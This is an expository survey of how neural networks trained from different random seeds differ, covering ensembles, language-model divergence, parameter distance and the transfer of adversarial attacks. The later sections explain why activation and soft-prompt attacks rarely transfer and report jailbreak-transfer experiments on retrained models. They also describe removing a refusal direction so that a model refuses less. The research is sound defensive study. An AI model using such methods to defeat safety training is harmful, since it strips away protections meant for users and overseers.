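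Fort and colleagues showed the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which are unlike the training data and fit none of the ten labels, and measured how far the predicted probabilities within a group spread around their average. The spread was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for points along one run, and 0.155 for variants made by random moves, so two networks with separate starts were much more likely to respond differently to such an image.

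Curves of low loss can connect separate runs, but the networks at the two ends still make different predictions. When Fort and colleagues followed such a curve, accuracy stayed fairly constant while the predictions changed from those of one network to those of the other. They conclude that separate runs reach different functions, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still explains the success of ensembles by this difference. It gives five networks as a common ensemble size, with diminishing returns beyond that.

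### Language models grow less alike as they improve

A language model predicts a probability for every possible next token, so a disagreement rate leaves out most of its output. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used KL divergence instead. They took Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds for each size. The seeds appear to belong to the full-seed series, with separate starting weights and data orders, rather than to the mislabelled weight-seed runs. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the predictions at 4,662 token positions in text kept out of training, and did so at many points between steps 0 and 128,000. They found four phases:

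| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly the same probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Each token's overall frequency, with little regard to context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Tokens that depend more and more on context |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Tokens that depend on longer stretches of context |

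Untrained models already agree fairly well because they all spread their predictions evenly. Agreement is highest around step 256, when every model has learned roughly how common each token is. Token frequency is a simple property of the training text, so it is the same for every seed. A model can use context in many partly successful ways, and the third phase suggests that different seeds begin with different ones.

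The models' average loss fell throughout, including during the phase when they grew less alike. This is possible because two models can improve by different amounts on the same token. If both first give the correct token a probability of 0.1, and later one gives it 0.6 and the other 0.3, both have improved but their predictions now differ.

The final phase begins around the time induction heads form. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may make the predictions of different seeds more stable, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. They also warn that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases and may have affected the shape of those phases.

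Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones ended with about as much divergence between seeds as they had before training, although they had become far better at predicting text. Much larger models might diverge even less between seeds, but the largest one tested had 410 million weights.

Agreement was also uneven across tokens. For frequent tokens, it levelled off at a fairly high value during the third phase. For rare tokens, seeds diverged sharply and ended up further apart than before training. Function words such as "the" and "of" showed more agreement than nouns, adjectives and verbs. At individual positions, the divergence ranged from 0.013 for "ptions", the end of a longer word, to 2.87 for "LEY" in capitals. Positions in the middle of the ranking were at about 0.41. For comparison, a model that gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.37 from one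 that gives them 50% each.

Most of this variation does not show up in the average loss, which barely differed between seeds of the DataDecide models, much as the accuracy of image classifiers barely varies between runs. Two language models can have nearly equal losses and still continue a sentence about an unusual name very differently.

### One surface in prediction space

The strongest claim that different networks behave alike comes from Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly with many dimensions. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, combining six architectures with different optimisers, batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay settings, data augmentation and random initial weights. They saved about 70 versions from each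 run and had 151,407 models after removing some that had failed for numerical reasons.

They built the surface from predictions alone:

1. Run every model on the same N images and record its probability for each of the C classes. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, this gives a point in a space with 450,000 dimensions.
2. Calculate the distance between every pair of models from these probabilities.
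3. Centre the table of distances, so that it describes positions relative to the average model.
4. Find the few coordinates that reproduce the table best. This is a relative of principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data with many dimensions.

The distance in the second step is the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the images:

$$d(u,v)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sqrt{p_u(c\mid x_n)\,p_v(c\mid x_n)}$$

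Here p_u(c | x_n) is the probability that model u gives to class c for image n. This distance, unlike one between weights, can compare networks of different designs and doesn't change when a network's neurons are reordered. Some of the resulting coordinates subtract from the distance, so a plot of the surface can make two similar models look far apart.

Three coordinates captured 76% of the structure in the table for training images, and fifty captured 98%. For test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. The paths differed most by architecture, then by optimiser and batch size. Different random starts led to very similar paths. Larger ResNets followed much the same path as smaller ones but moved along it faster.

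Part of this regularity arises because all successful runs start and end with similar predictions on the training images. An untrained network gives every class about the same probability, and a successfully trained one gives nearly all the probability to the correct labels. To remove the shared starting point, Mao and colleagues first trained some networks on randomly assigned labels and then switched them to the correct ones. Most were close to the usual paths after about three passes through the data, so the paths depend on more than where a network starts. Mao and colleagues suggest that networks of all kinds learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last.

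The surface mainly describes how far training has progressed, and training changes a network's predictions far more than finished runs differ from each other. With ten classes, the distance from an untrained network that gives every class equal probability to the correct labels is half the natural logarithm of 10, or 1.15. Two finished networks might give identical probabilities for 95% of the images, while on the other 5% one gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other reverses them. The distance between these networks would be only 0.026, about 2% of the distance covered in training. Two networks can therefore be close together on the surface and still disagree as often as Jordan's did.

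Some models also lie well away from the surface. Mao and colleagues looked at models at a distance of more than 2 from the correct labels, which is further away than an untrained network. Early in training, most of these had been trained by SGD with large batches, and later most had been trained with Adam. On test images, even the successful runs ended in different places, up to 0.58 from the correct labels, compared with 0.02 on the training images. The results are good evidence that networks learn in a similar order, but much weaker evidence that they end up computing the same function.

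### Whether parameter distance predicts disagreement

Parameter distance can't predict disagreement well among independently initialized networks because it hardly varies. Relative distance is about √2 for nearly every pair, yet Summers and Dinneen's pairs disagreed on about twice as many test images as Jordan's. The networks' error rates account for most of that difference. The evidence from language models is similar. Divergence between Pythia models with different seeds fell, rose and fell again during training, while the relative distance between DataDecide models with different seeds was close to √2 at every measurement.

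An experimenter could look for a weaker relationship between distance and behavior by training many pairs of networks from independent starts, reordering the neurons in each pair to match, and checking whether the pairs that remain furthest apart disagree most often in their predictions. The comparison would have to hold accuracy fixed, because less accurate networks disagree more at any distance.

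Distance is more informative when networks start from the same weights. Fort and colleagues found that versions saved during a single run made similar predictions when their weights were similar. But versions saved close together in time share most of their training, which would make both their weights and their predictions similar. The variants made by randomly changing a network's weights show that the weights can end up far from their original values without changing many of the network's answers.

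Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at different points in training, then continued with the same seed. The earlier the change, the more the final predictions differed from those of the unaltered run. When the change came at the start of a 128-pass run, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, almost as many as the 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. After short runs, the altered networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for different seeds, so a common start still made some difference.

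Jordan didn't measure the distance between the weights, but in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, earlier changes of this kind also led to larger barriers, and barriers rose with distance. How early two runs separate may therefore explain much of the connection between distance and disagreement.

Distance is less closely related to behavior when the runs have different training data, as with the GPT-2 copies that Biggs and colleagues trained on different mixes of text. Runs that start from the same weights and end up close together will probably behave alike, but a large distance predicts poorly how often they will disagree.

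Researchers have also reached different conclusions about which random choices matter most. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights had more effect on predictions than the data order did. Jordan found that after long training, varying any one of the starting weights, data order or augmentation produced as much variation in accuracy as varying all three. The learning rate probably explains the difference. Jordan describes the rate in the earlier experiments as below the best value, and Fort and colleagues found that data order mattered more at higher learning rates.

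### Internal mechanisms across seeds

Two models can compute the same answer in different ways, so matching outputs don't show that they learned the same mechanism. A shared mechanism can also be hard to recognise from weights or raw activations, as the high CKA between Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 models suggests.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) avoids the problem of coordinates by comparing attention scores. For each text, an attention head produces a table of how strongly each token draws on every other token. Rotations inside the head don't affect this table, and its rows and columns stand for the same tokens in every model, so heads from different seeds can be compared directly. The paper argues that comparing seeds is essential for research on circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. A circuit found in one trained model may not exist in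 the same form in another, so a claim about how models in general perform a task requires evidence from several seeds.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) examines whole models instead of single heads. It measures how strongly each part of a model responds to small changes in the data, and maps tokens with similar patterns of response close together. Four models trained from different seeds produced maps with the same large-scale layout, including a separate group related to spaces in text, which the paper names the "spacing fin". The fin developed differently across the models, because in two of them some tokens broke away from the main body of the map during training, and in the other two they did not. The paper reports that it examined the other seeds less closely than the first, and it does not establish what caused the difference. The results show that the layout isn't peculiar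 to one run, but four seeds are too few to estimate how often such differences occur.

Models with the same loss can also differ in what they can do. For *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models with 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. One started from random weights, and the others were first trained on different kinds of artificial data, such as logical derivations or nested brackets. The derivation model and the bracket model both reached a perplexity (a measure of loss) of 11.07, but on 17 language tasks the derivation model averaged 87.4% accuracy and the bracket model 80.3%. The middle layers of the derivation model were also less similar, as measured by CKA, to those of the model that started from random weights.

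These four models were prepared differently, so the seven-point gap isn't an estimate of how much two ordinary seeds would differ. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of the prepared models reached 80%, which may make the best model's lead look larger than it would on a wider selection.

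## Parameter distance and the transfer of adversarial images

An attacker who trains a substitute network from a new seed gets weights almost unrelated to the target's. If this difference in weights gave the two networks different weaknesses, attacks would rarely transfer, and a defender could protect a group of networks by training them to be far apart in parameter space. Wiedeman and Wang (2021) tested this idea in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* by controlling the distance directly.

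### Setting the distance between two networks

Wiedeman and Wang trained pairs of small convolutional networks side by side on MNIST for 10 passes through the data. Both networks in a pair processed the same batches, and training minimised the sum of three terms:

$$L_1+L_2+\lambda\big(D-\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2\big)^2$$

L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' classification losses, and D is the target squared distance. The experimenters set D to 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 or 3,000 in different trials, with λ = 0.00001. If a pair's squared distance is off by 2,000, the penalty is 40, compared with a loss of about 2.3 for a network that guesses among ten digits. If it is off by 100, the penalty is only 0.1. Training therefore strongly favored pairs near their target distance.

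They then attacked one network in each pair with the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. This method calculates once how the loss responds to each pixel, then changes every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

If pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 0.1 changes each pixel by a tenth of the range. Larger changes transferred to the other network more often, but the transfer rate did not correlate with parameter distance.

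### How much the null result shows

The targets look widely spread because they are squared distances. The distances themselves run from 31.6 to 54.8, a factor of 1.7. No pair was meant to end up close together, so the experiment compares distant networks with somewhat more distant ones. The same adversarial images fool two networks with identical weights, so the transfer rate at zero distance is 100%. Unless it is always 100%, it must depend on distance somewhere below this range.

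The distance between two networks can also grow with little change in what they compute. Two perpendicular weight vectors of length 22.4 have a squared distance of about 1,000. Stretching both to length 38.7 raises this to about 3,000, but the distance relative to their length stays at √2. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales all the output scores equally and leaves every predicted label unchanged. Reordering or rescaling individual neurons can also add distance without changing the outputs.

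The penalty makes such harmless changes likely. With plain gradient descent, it moves the first network's weights in proportion to

$$\big(D-\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2\big)\,(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

and the second network's by the same amount in the opposite direction. When the networks are too close, this stretches whatever difference they already have. If they started from separate random weights, most of that difference has nothing to do with the task. The classification losses resist only changes that make the networks worse, so the extra distance can build up in directions that barely affect the output.

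The two networks in a pair aren't independent runs, because they share every batch and influence each other through the penalty. Sharing batches may have made the networks in every pair more alike than independent runs would be. MNIST is also an easy task, and small networks may have fewer ways to solve it than to solve a harder one.

The experiment is good evidence that pushing two networks apart in this way doesn't protect one from attacks built on the other, but much weaker evidence about distances that arise from training itself. Measuring attack transfer between copies of a network that diverge at different times, like those in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, would cover a wider range of distances, including very small ones.

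### Features related by a linear map

Wiedeman and Wang propose that networks far apart in parameter space extract the same features but express them in different coordinates. Suppose one network has features p and q, and another has p + q and p − q. The first scores a digit as 3p + q, and the second as 2(p + q) + (p − q), which also equals 3p + q. An attack that changes the first network's score changes the second's by the same amount, even though their individual features and the weights on them differ.

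To look for such a relation, they collected activations from a late hidden layer of both networks and used linear regression to predict the second network's from the first's. They measured the fit by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared prediction error}}{\text{total squared size of the second network's features}}$$

The preprint reports a high correlation at every parameter distance, for attacked images as well as ordinary ones. It gives the average as "< 0.975", where 1 is a perfect fit. The "<" is probably a misprint for ">", because the argument depends on a high value and the abstract of the journal version, *Disrupting adversarial transferability in deep neural networks* (2022), describes "a high linear correlation".

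A regression can get a high value without predicting any of the variation in the features, because the preprint's formula measures the total size of the features from zero instead of from their mean. For example, if each feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a regression that predicts only the mean scores 0.8. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, which applies the same method to heart recordings, subtracts the mean first.

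The score also depends on the number of images. A regression with 64 features and 500 images would score about 0.13 even if the two networks' features were unrelated and the means had been subtracted, because it can partly fit chance patterns. With as many features as images, it could fit any features perfectly.

We might also expect a good fit between the late layers of any two digit classifiers. Suppose each network gave all images of the same digit identical features, so that it had only ten feature vectors. As long as the first network's ten vectors span at least nine dimensions, some linear map plus a constant shift sends them exactly to the second network's. R² would then be 1 just because both networks recognise the digits, however differently they do it. The fit on attacked images is better evidence of shared features, because the correct labels alone don't determine how a network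 responds to those images.

A ReLU network behaves as a linear function in a small region around almost any input. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* fitted maps between these local functions for five MNIST networks. Many of the mapped networks kept a high accuracy, but none did better than either of its two original networks. In the paper's examples, the mapped functions resembled those of the target network but were not equivalent to them.

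### Penalising the linear relation

The second experiment replaced the distance penalty with a penalty on how well one network's features predict the other's. Apart from a small constant that prevents division problems, the new penalty is

$$-\log(1-R^2)$$

with a weight of 0.05 in the training objective. It pushes hardest against near-perfect fits. In the pairs that Wiedeman and Wang use as an illustration, R² was 0.991 after ordinary training and 0.605 with the penalty. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to penalties of 4.7 and 0.9 before weighting.

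The penalty clearly lowered the transfer rate at all three attack strengths tested (ε = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15), but many attacks still transferred, especially the stronger ones. The rates appear in charts without stated values.

Accuracy on unaltered images changed little. It averaged 94.5% for ordinary convolutional pairs and 95.4% for penalised ones, though the preprint also mentions a fall from 97% to 94.9%. For fully connected networks, it fell from 98.2% to 96.2%. Lost accuracy wouldn't explain the lower transfer rate, since a less accurate target should misclassify more attacked images.

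This intervention is better evidence for their explanation than the regression is, because changing the relation between the features changed how often attacks transferred. But it doesn't isolate the linear relation as the cause, since the penalty could also have made each network less sensitive to small changes in its input or changed which parts of an image it relied on.

Wiedeman and Wang also built a system in which two pathways share most of their layers. Both pathways compress an image and then reconstruct it, and a classifier labels the result. The pathways separate only around the most compressed layer, where the same penalty applies. Some attacks made one pathway reconstruct the wrong digit while the other reconstructed the right one, so networks can share most of their weights and still respond differently to an attack. Giving the pathways more separate layers considerably improved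 their accuracy under attack, probably because a disturbance in a shared layer reaches both.

### Attack directions that two networks share

Attacks also transfer between networks of different designs, for which no parameter distance exists. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) investigated how many perpendicular changes to an image would fool one such network, and how many of those would also fool another.

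Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small change along g raises the loss most, and a change of the same length at an angle to g raises it in proportion to the cosine of that angle. For perpendicular directions, the squared cosines can't add up to more than 1. The largest number of perpendicular directions that all have a cosine of at least α with g is therefore

$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right\rfloor$$

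or the number of pixels if that is smaller. If a fifth of the maximum rise in loss is enough to fool the network, up to 25 perpendicular directions will work. The calculation treats the loss as linear, so Tramèr and colleagues tested the resulting images on the networks.

The attacks were built on one MNIST network and tried on another of a different design. For the fully connected networks, the changes to an image could have a length of up to 5. For comparison, changing each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a length of 2.8.

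| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of directions that fool the first network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Average number that also fool the second | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random combinations that fool the first network | 99% | 80% |
| Random combinations that fool the second | 89% | 63% |

The paper's headline figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the first column. The convolutional networks shared only about two, and they are the closer comparison for Wiedeman and Wang's distance experiment.

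Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between decision boundaries, the places in input space where networks switch from one label to another. In the direction of an attack, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the original image on average, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first's. A change of about 2 would typically cross both boundaries, and the attacks had a length of 5. An attack that goes well past the first network's boundary can cross the second's even if the two don't match exactly.

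Adversarial images may transfer between networks partly because of the data. Tramèr and colleagues derived conditions under which moving an image along the difference between two classes' average images fools simple classifiers. An attacker can calculate this direction without using any network's weights. But Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a variant of MNIST on which a linear model and a quadratic model were both accurate and easy to attack, yet attacks did not transfer between them.

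### Decision boundaries across seeds and training methods

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) criticise the count of shared dimensions. Tramèr's method finds perpendicular changes and then clips each pixel to its allowed range, which can alter the angles between the changes. For example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) to two pixels are perpendicular. If both pixels are black, they can't get darker, so clipping turns the second change into (1, 0), which is at 45° to the first. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no two clipped changes were exactly perpendicular.

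This makes 25 an unreliable count of independent directions. It has less effect on the evidence that attacks transfer, because the altered images still fooled both networks.

Paiton and colleagues kept pixels within their valid range during the search. They looked for the shortest change that makes a network mislabel an image, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. They found 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, and the distance to the decision boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. The boundary was also close in most of the directions between them. The search was harder on MNIST, where they found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the test images.

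To check the effect of the seed, they trained MNIST networks with five seeds. A given image's distance to the boundary varied less between seeds than the distance varied between images for one seed. They used only one seed for each CIFAR-10 network, so the evidence for consistency across seeds comes from MNIST.

The training method made a much larger difference. Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. An ordinary MNIST network and an adversarially trained one had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, 98.59% and 98.56%. Under attacks of length 2, accuracy fell to 1.8% for the ordinary network and 69.0% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also made the CIFAR-10 boundaries flatter, and affected their distance and curvature more than the choice between two architectures did.

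Relative distance would be a poor indicator of this difference, since it should be about √2 for independently initialized networks whether or not one was adversarially trained.

Tramèr and colleagues found a smaller effect. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap between the boundaries rose only from 0.32 to 0.63, and attacks of length 5 could still cross both. The type of adversarial training may explain the difference, because training on one-step attacks such as FGSM gives little protection against stronger ones.

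Attacks may not transfer between networks trained from different seeds, even if the networks' boundaries are at similar distances from an image. Two networks could both have a boundary at a distance of 2 but in perpendicular directions, so a short attack on one would leave the other unaffected. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundaries' distance and curvature, but transfer also depends on whether the boundaries lie in the same places.

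### Gradients as a better guide to transfer

Comparing the networks' gradients with respect to the image captures that information about direction. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the substitute's and the target's losses. An attack of small length r along g₁ raises the target's loss by about

$$r\,\lVert g_2\rVert\cos(g_1,g_2)$$

An attack of the same length built directly on the target would raise it by r‖g₂‖. If the cosine is 0.3, the transferred attack is 30% as effective by this measure and would have to be about 3.3 times as long to have the same effect. Two random directions in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in magnitude. Short attacks that transfer well therefore suggest that the two networks respond to an image in related ways.

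These gradients depend only on the functions the networks compute, so symmetries such as reordering neurons don't affect them. This gives them a large advantage over parameter distance when two networks are initialized independently.

Later research on transfer has concentrated on gradients and smoothness. Smoothness matters because the formula above treats the loss as linear, which is less accurate when gradients change quickly with the image. *Enhancing adversarial transferability with adversarial weight tuning* (2025) credits Yang and colleagues (2021) with the first theoretical link between both properties and transfer. It also describes several methods that adjust a substitute's weights to make the network smoother, so that attacks built on it work better on other networks.

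*Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense* uses a related theorem to analyse a network that redraws some of its parameters at random each time it runs. An attacker builds an image against one set of parameters, but the network processes it with another. Although the defence works by changing the parameters, the theorem's upper limit on transfer doesn't include the distance between the two sets, and depends instead on the size of the attack, the smoothness of the two versions of the network and their gradients, among other quantities.

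No later experiment appears to have repeated Wiedeman and Wang's test of parameter distance on harder images or with independently trained pairs of networks. Such a test would need to record both the cosine between the networks' input gradients and the distance between their weights. If adversarial images transferred equally often between networks with similar gradients, whatever the distance between their weights, then measuring that distance would not improve predictions of transfer.

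## Attacks on inputs, attacks on internal states, and traits passed through training data

An adversarial image can fool two networks whose weights are almost unrelated, because both receive the same pixels. Other attacks change the activations inside a network, so their effect depends on how that network arranges its neurons. Adversarial images transfer between image classifiers, and jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer requests it should refuse, transfer between language models. But in 2024 two research groups found that images designed to jailbreak one vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) hardly ever worked on another. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain this result using the difference between attacks on inputs and attacks on activations.

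### Two networks with the same function

Suppose that a network's last hidden layer has H activations, written φ(x) for an input x, and that the output is their weighted sum, f(x) = w · φ(x). The vector w is the readout. Now take any invertible matrix Q and build a second network with activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and readout Qᵀw. Its output is

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\varphi(x)\big)=w\cdot\varphi(x)$$

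so the two networks compute the same function. If an attacker changes the input to x + δ, both outputs become w · φ(x + δ). Every attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly, however far apart the networks' weights are.

An attacker who can reach inside the network might instead add a vector δ to the activations. This changes the first output by w · δ and the second by

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta=w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

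The attack harms both networks equally only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. This holds for every δ only if the two readouts are identical.

With two activations and w = (3, 4), the most effective change of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the first output by 5. If Q is a quarter turn, the second readout is (4, −3) and the same change has no effect on the second output. If Q only swaps the two neurons, the second readout is (4, 3) and the same change raises the second output by 4.8.

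Gupta and colleagues calculate what happens when Q is a random rotation (reflections are also allowed). The transfer ratio R is the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first. For the most effective attack of a given length, R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation sends w in a random direction, so R has a typical size of 1/√H, like the cosine of two random starting vectors. In a large layer R is close to normally distributed, and its mean absolute value is

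$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert R\rvert\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

This is 0.035 for H = 512 and 0.012 for H = 4,096. An attack on the activations would typically have only a few per cent of its original effect on the second network, and half the time it would push the output in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with H, but their formula shows the typical harm falling only as 1/√H. What falls exponentially is the chance of strong transfer:

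$$\Pr\big(\lvert R\rvert\ge t\big)\le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

The chance of keeping at least a fifth of the effect is below about 1 in 14,000 for H = 512 and below 10⁻³⁵ for H = 4,096.

Real networks do not necessarily differ by a random rotation. The exact symmetries of a ReLU layer are reordering and rescaling its neurons. Reordering gives a similarly small ratio if the readout weights average zero, but a nonzero mean makes the ratio larger. If the mean equals the standard deviation, the expected ratio is about one half. Separately trained networks also compute somewhat different functions, so even attacks on the input may not transfer perfectly.

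### Tests on images and language

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, changing only the seed. They then searched for a single change that would make some of the networks classify 20 images from one class as another chosen class, and tested it on the rest. Changes to the pixels worked about as well or slightly less well on the new networks. Changes to the activations rarely transferred, although some made in the first layer did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations have diverged less in that layer. Making the activation attacks stronger or building them on several networks at once didn't help them transfer.

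These networks were trained independently, unlike the MNIST pairs whose distance Wiedeman and Wang controlled, so they provide better evidence about ordinary seeds. Their weights were probably near the usual relative distance of √2, though Gupta and colleagues didn't measure it. The attacks were strong, with limits of 0.25 to 1.0 on the change to any pixel. If pixels run from 0 to 1, even the lowest limit allows changes a person could easily see. Subtler attacks might transfer less often.

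For language models, the equivalent of an attack on the activations was a soft prompt, which is a set of learned vectors that enters the model alongside the vectors for the user's words but doesn't correspond to any text. Gupta and colleagues attacked eight models, in three groups whose members used vectors of the same length. Soft prompts built for one model almost always failed on the others in its group. This is weaker evidence than the image experiment because the models also differed in their training data and design. The attacks' success also varied widely between repeats, even on the model they were built for.

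Soft prompts did transfer between models with a common origin. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-weight Llama model on three datasets and saved several versions during training, for a total of 13 related models including the original. Many soft prompts built on one version worked just as well on others. The average cosine similarity between two versions' activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

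CKA was less useful for telling these cases apart, because it was above 0.99 for the related models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent ones. CKA ignores rotations, even though a rotation is enough to stop an attack on the activations from transferring. The formula in the paper also doesn't subtract the means, and this omission can raise the score.

Closeness in parameter space therefore helps this kind of attacker. Lightly fine-tuned copies of a model stay near its weights and keep its coordinates, so an attack on one copy's activations has a good chance of working on another. Gupta and colleagues suggest that randomly permuting a model's weights might defend it. Reordering the model's main vector would disrupt soft prompts without changing the model's answers, but text attacks would work just as well.

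### Why images are a difficult case

The vision-language models in these experiments pass an image through a vision network and then a projector, a small network that converts the result into vectors for the language model. Gupta and colleagues built text attacks on two such models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success rates on the new models ranged from 0 to 100%, and were often higher on models that shared a language model family with the original two. Sharing a vision network made little difference. In the earlier research, image attacks had hardly transferred, even when built on eight models together.

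Gupta and colleagues argue that an image affects the language model much as a change to its activations would, and that each projector maps images into its own coordinates. In support, they found that attacks on the projector's output vectors could transfer, but attacks on the image did not.

This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the derivation. An image is an input to the whole system, so two systems that computed the same function of images and text would be equally vulnerable to it, whatever coordinates their projectors used. The failure of image attacks suggests that the models respond differently to these unusual images. The projectors may be the reason, but different coordinates alone would not explain the failure.

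### The same jailbreaks on retrained language models

Chang and colleagues tested whether jailbreak prompts, which attack a model through its input, work equally well on language models that differ only in training randomness. They used all 75 of DataDecide's billion-weight models, three for each dataset. They gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to make 150 models. They then tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public sources 20 times on every model and recorded how often the model did not refuse.

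To test whether two models failed on the same prompts, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' failure rates across prompts. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, which lowers the correlation even between identical models. The researchers corrected for this by dividing by a measure of how consistent each model's own results were. In the table, a prompt counts as reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten. Each attack template can be wrapped around different requests.

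| Models compared | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompts that stay reliable | Best template stays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different order of safety examples | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Same pretraining data, different run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Different pretraining data and run | 0.779 | 58.7% | Not given |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new pretraining data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. A model's pattern of refusals was enough to pick out the other model from the same pretraining run, among 75 candidates, every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, the match was still correct 98% of the time on average.

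Chang and colleagues registered their predictions before running the experiments. They correctly predicted the order of the three correlations, but they expected the pretraining data to matter at least as much as the run, and the run mattered more. They also expected the effect of changing runs to shrink steadily as models grew, but it was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with a billion. They report these wrong predictions, which makes the results more credible, and disclose departures from their plan, including a decision to continue after a check failed, when they had planned to stop.

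The pretraining data mattered more for how often models failed to refuse, accounting for an estimated 49% of the variation, compared with 32% for the run and 19% for the order of safety examples. These estimates are imprecise.

The safety data can matter more than either the training run or the pretraining data. When Chang and colleagues gave two copies of the same pretrained model different safety datasets, the correlation between the copies was only 0.558. Their finding that the run matters more than the data therefore applies to pretraining data, in models with the same safety training.

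The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain, because the program that classified the responses missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but an audit lowered this to 27.8%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand and still found a gap between models from the same run and models from different runs. Without the correction for sampling noise, this gap was 0.156, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. Errors by the program therefore don't explain the whole effect, but the interval is wide.

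### Which random choices mattered

Chang and colleagues trained one model that shared only its starting weights with an existing run, and another that shared only the data order, to separate the effects of the two. After safety training, pairs that shared either one had an average correlation of 0.822, and pairs that shared neither had 0.823. Neither factor had a detectable effect on which jailbreaks worked.

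Using the same starting weights and data order made only a small difference. Models from such runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on this dataset and 0.985 for models from one pretraining run. Small variations in hardware arithmetic made repeated runs differ almost as much as runs with different seeds, both in this correlation and in the distance between weights.

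The most important factor is whether two models shared all of pretraining, and models that did are also close in parameter space. When Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of one pretrained model with the same seed, but distributed the calculations differently across processors, the resulting models were about 9 apart in parameter space and had a correlation of 0.9999. With different safety-training seeds, they were about 34 apart and had a correlation of 0.984. Sharing only the initial random weights does far less to keep models close, because pretraining has many more steps than safety training over which the runs can diverge.

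### Do input attacks really transfer?

These results limit but do not contradict the claim that attacks on inputs transfer. The derivation applies to networks with exactly the same function, whereas separate pretraining runs learn similar functions that can disagree on particular prompts. Many jailbreaks still transferred between runs. Chang and colleagues found that the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93.1% as often on a model from another run with the same data, compared with 99.4% as often on a model from the same run.

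This high figure measures transfer somewhat differently from the image experiments. All the prompts came from public collections, and nobody had tailored them to any of the 150 models. A prompt that works on many language models will probably work on two more. An attack built for one model could exploit weaknesses particular to that model and so transfer less often.

To look for weaknesses to specific combinations of attack template and request, Chang and colleagues subtracted each template's overall strength and each request's overall difficulty. On the prompts where this was possible, the gap in agreement between models from the same run and models from different runs rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from different runs therefore agree partly because some attacks are strong and some requests are easy, and they agree much less about specific combinations.

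Chang and colleagues also compared the activations behind the models' refusals. Earlier researchers had found that a language model's refusals often depend on one direction in its activations, and that removing this direction makes the model refuse much less. In twelve models from three pretraining runs, removing the direction found in a different run had almost no effect. Directions from different runs were nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.019 and 0.032.

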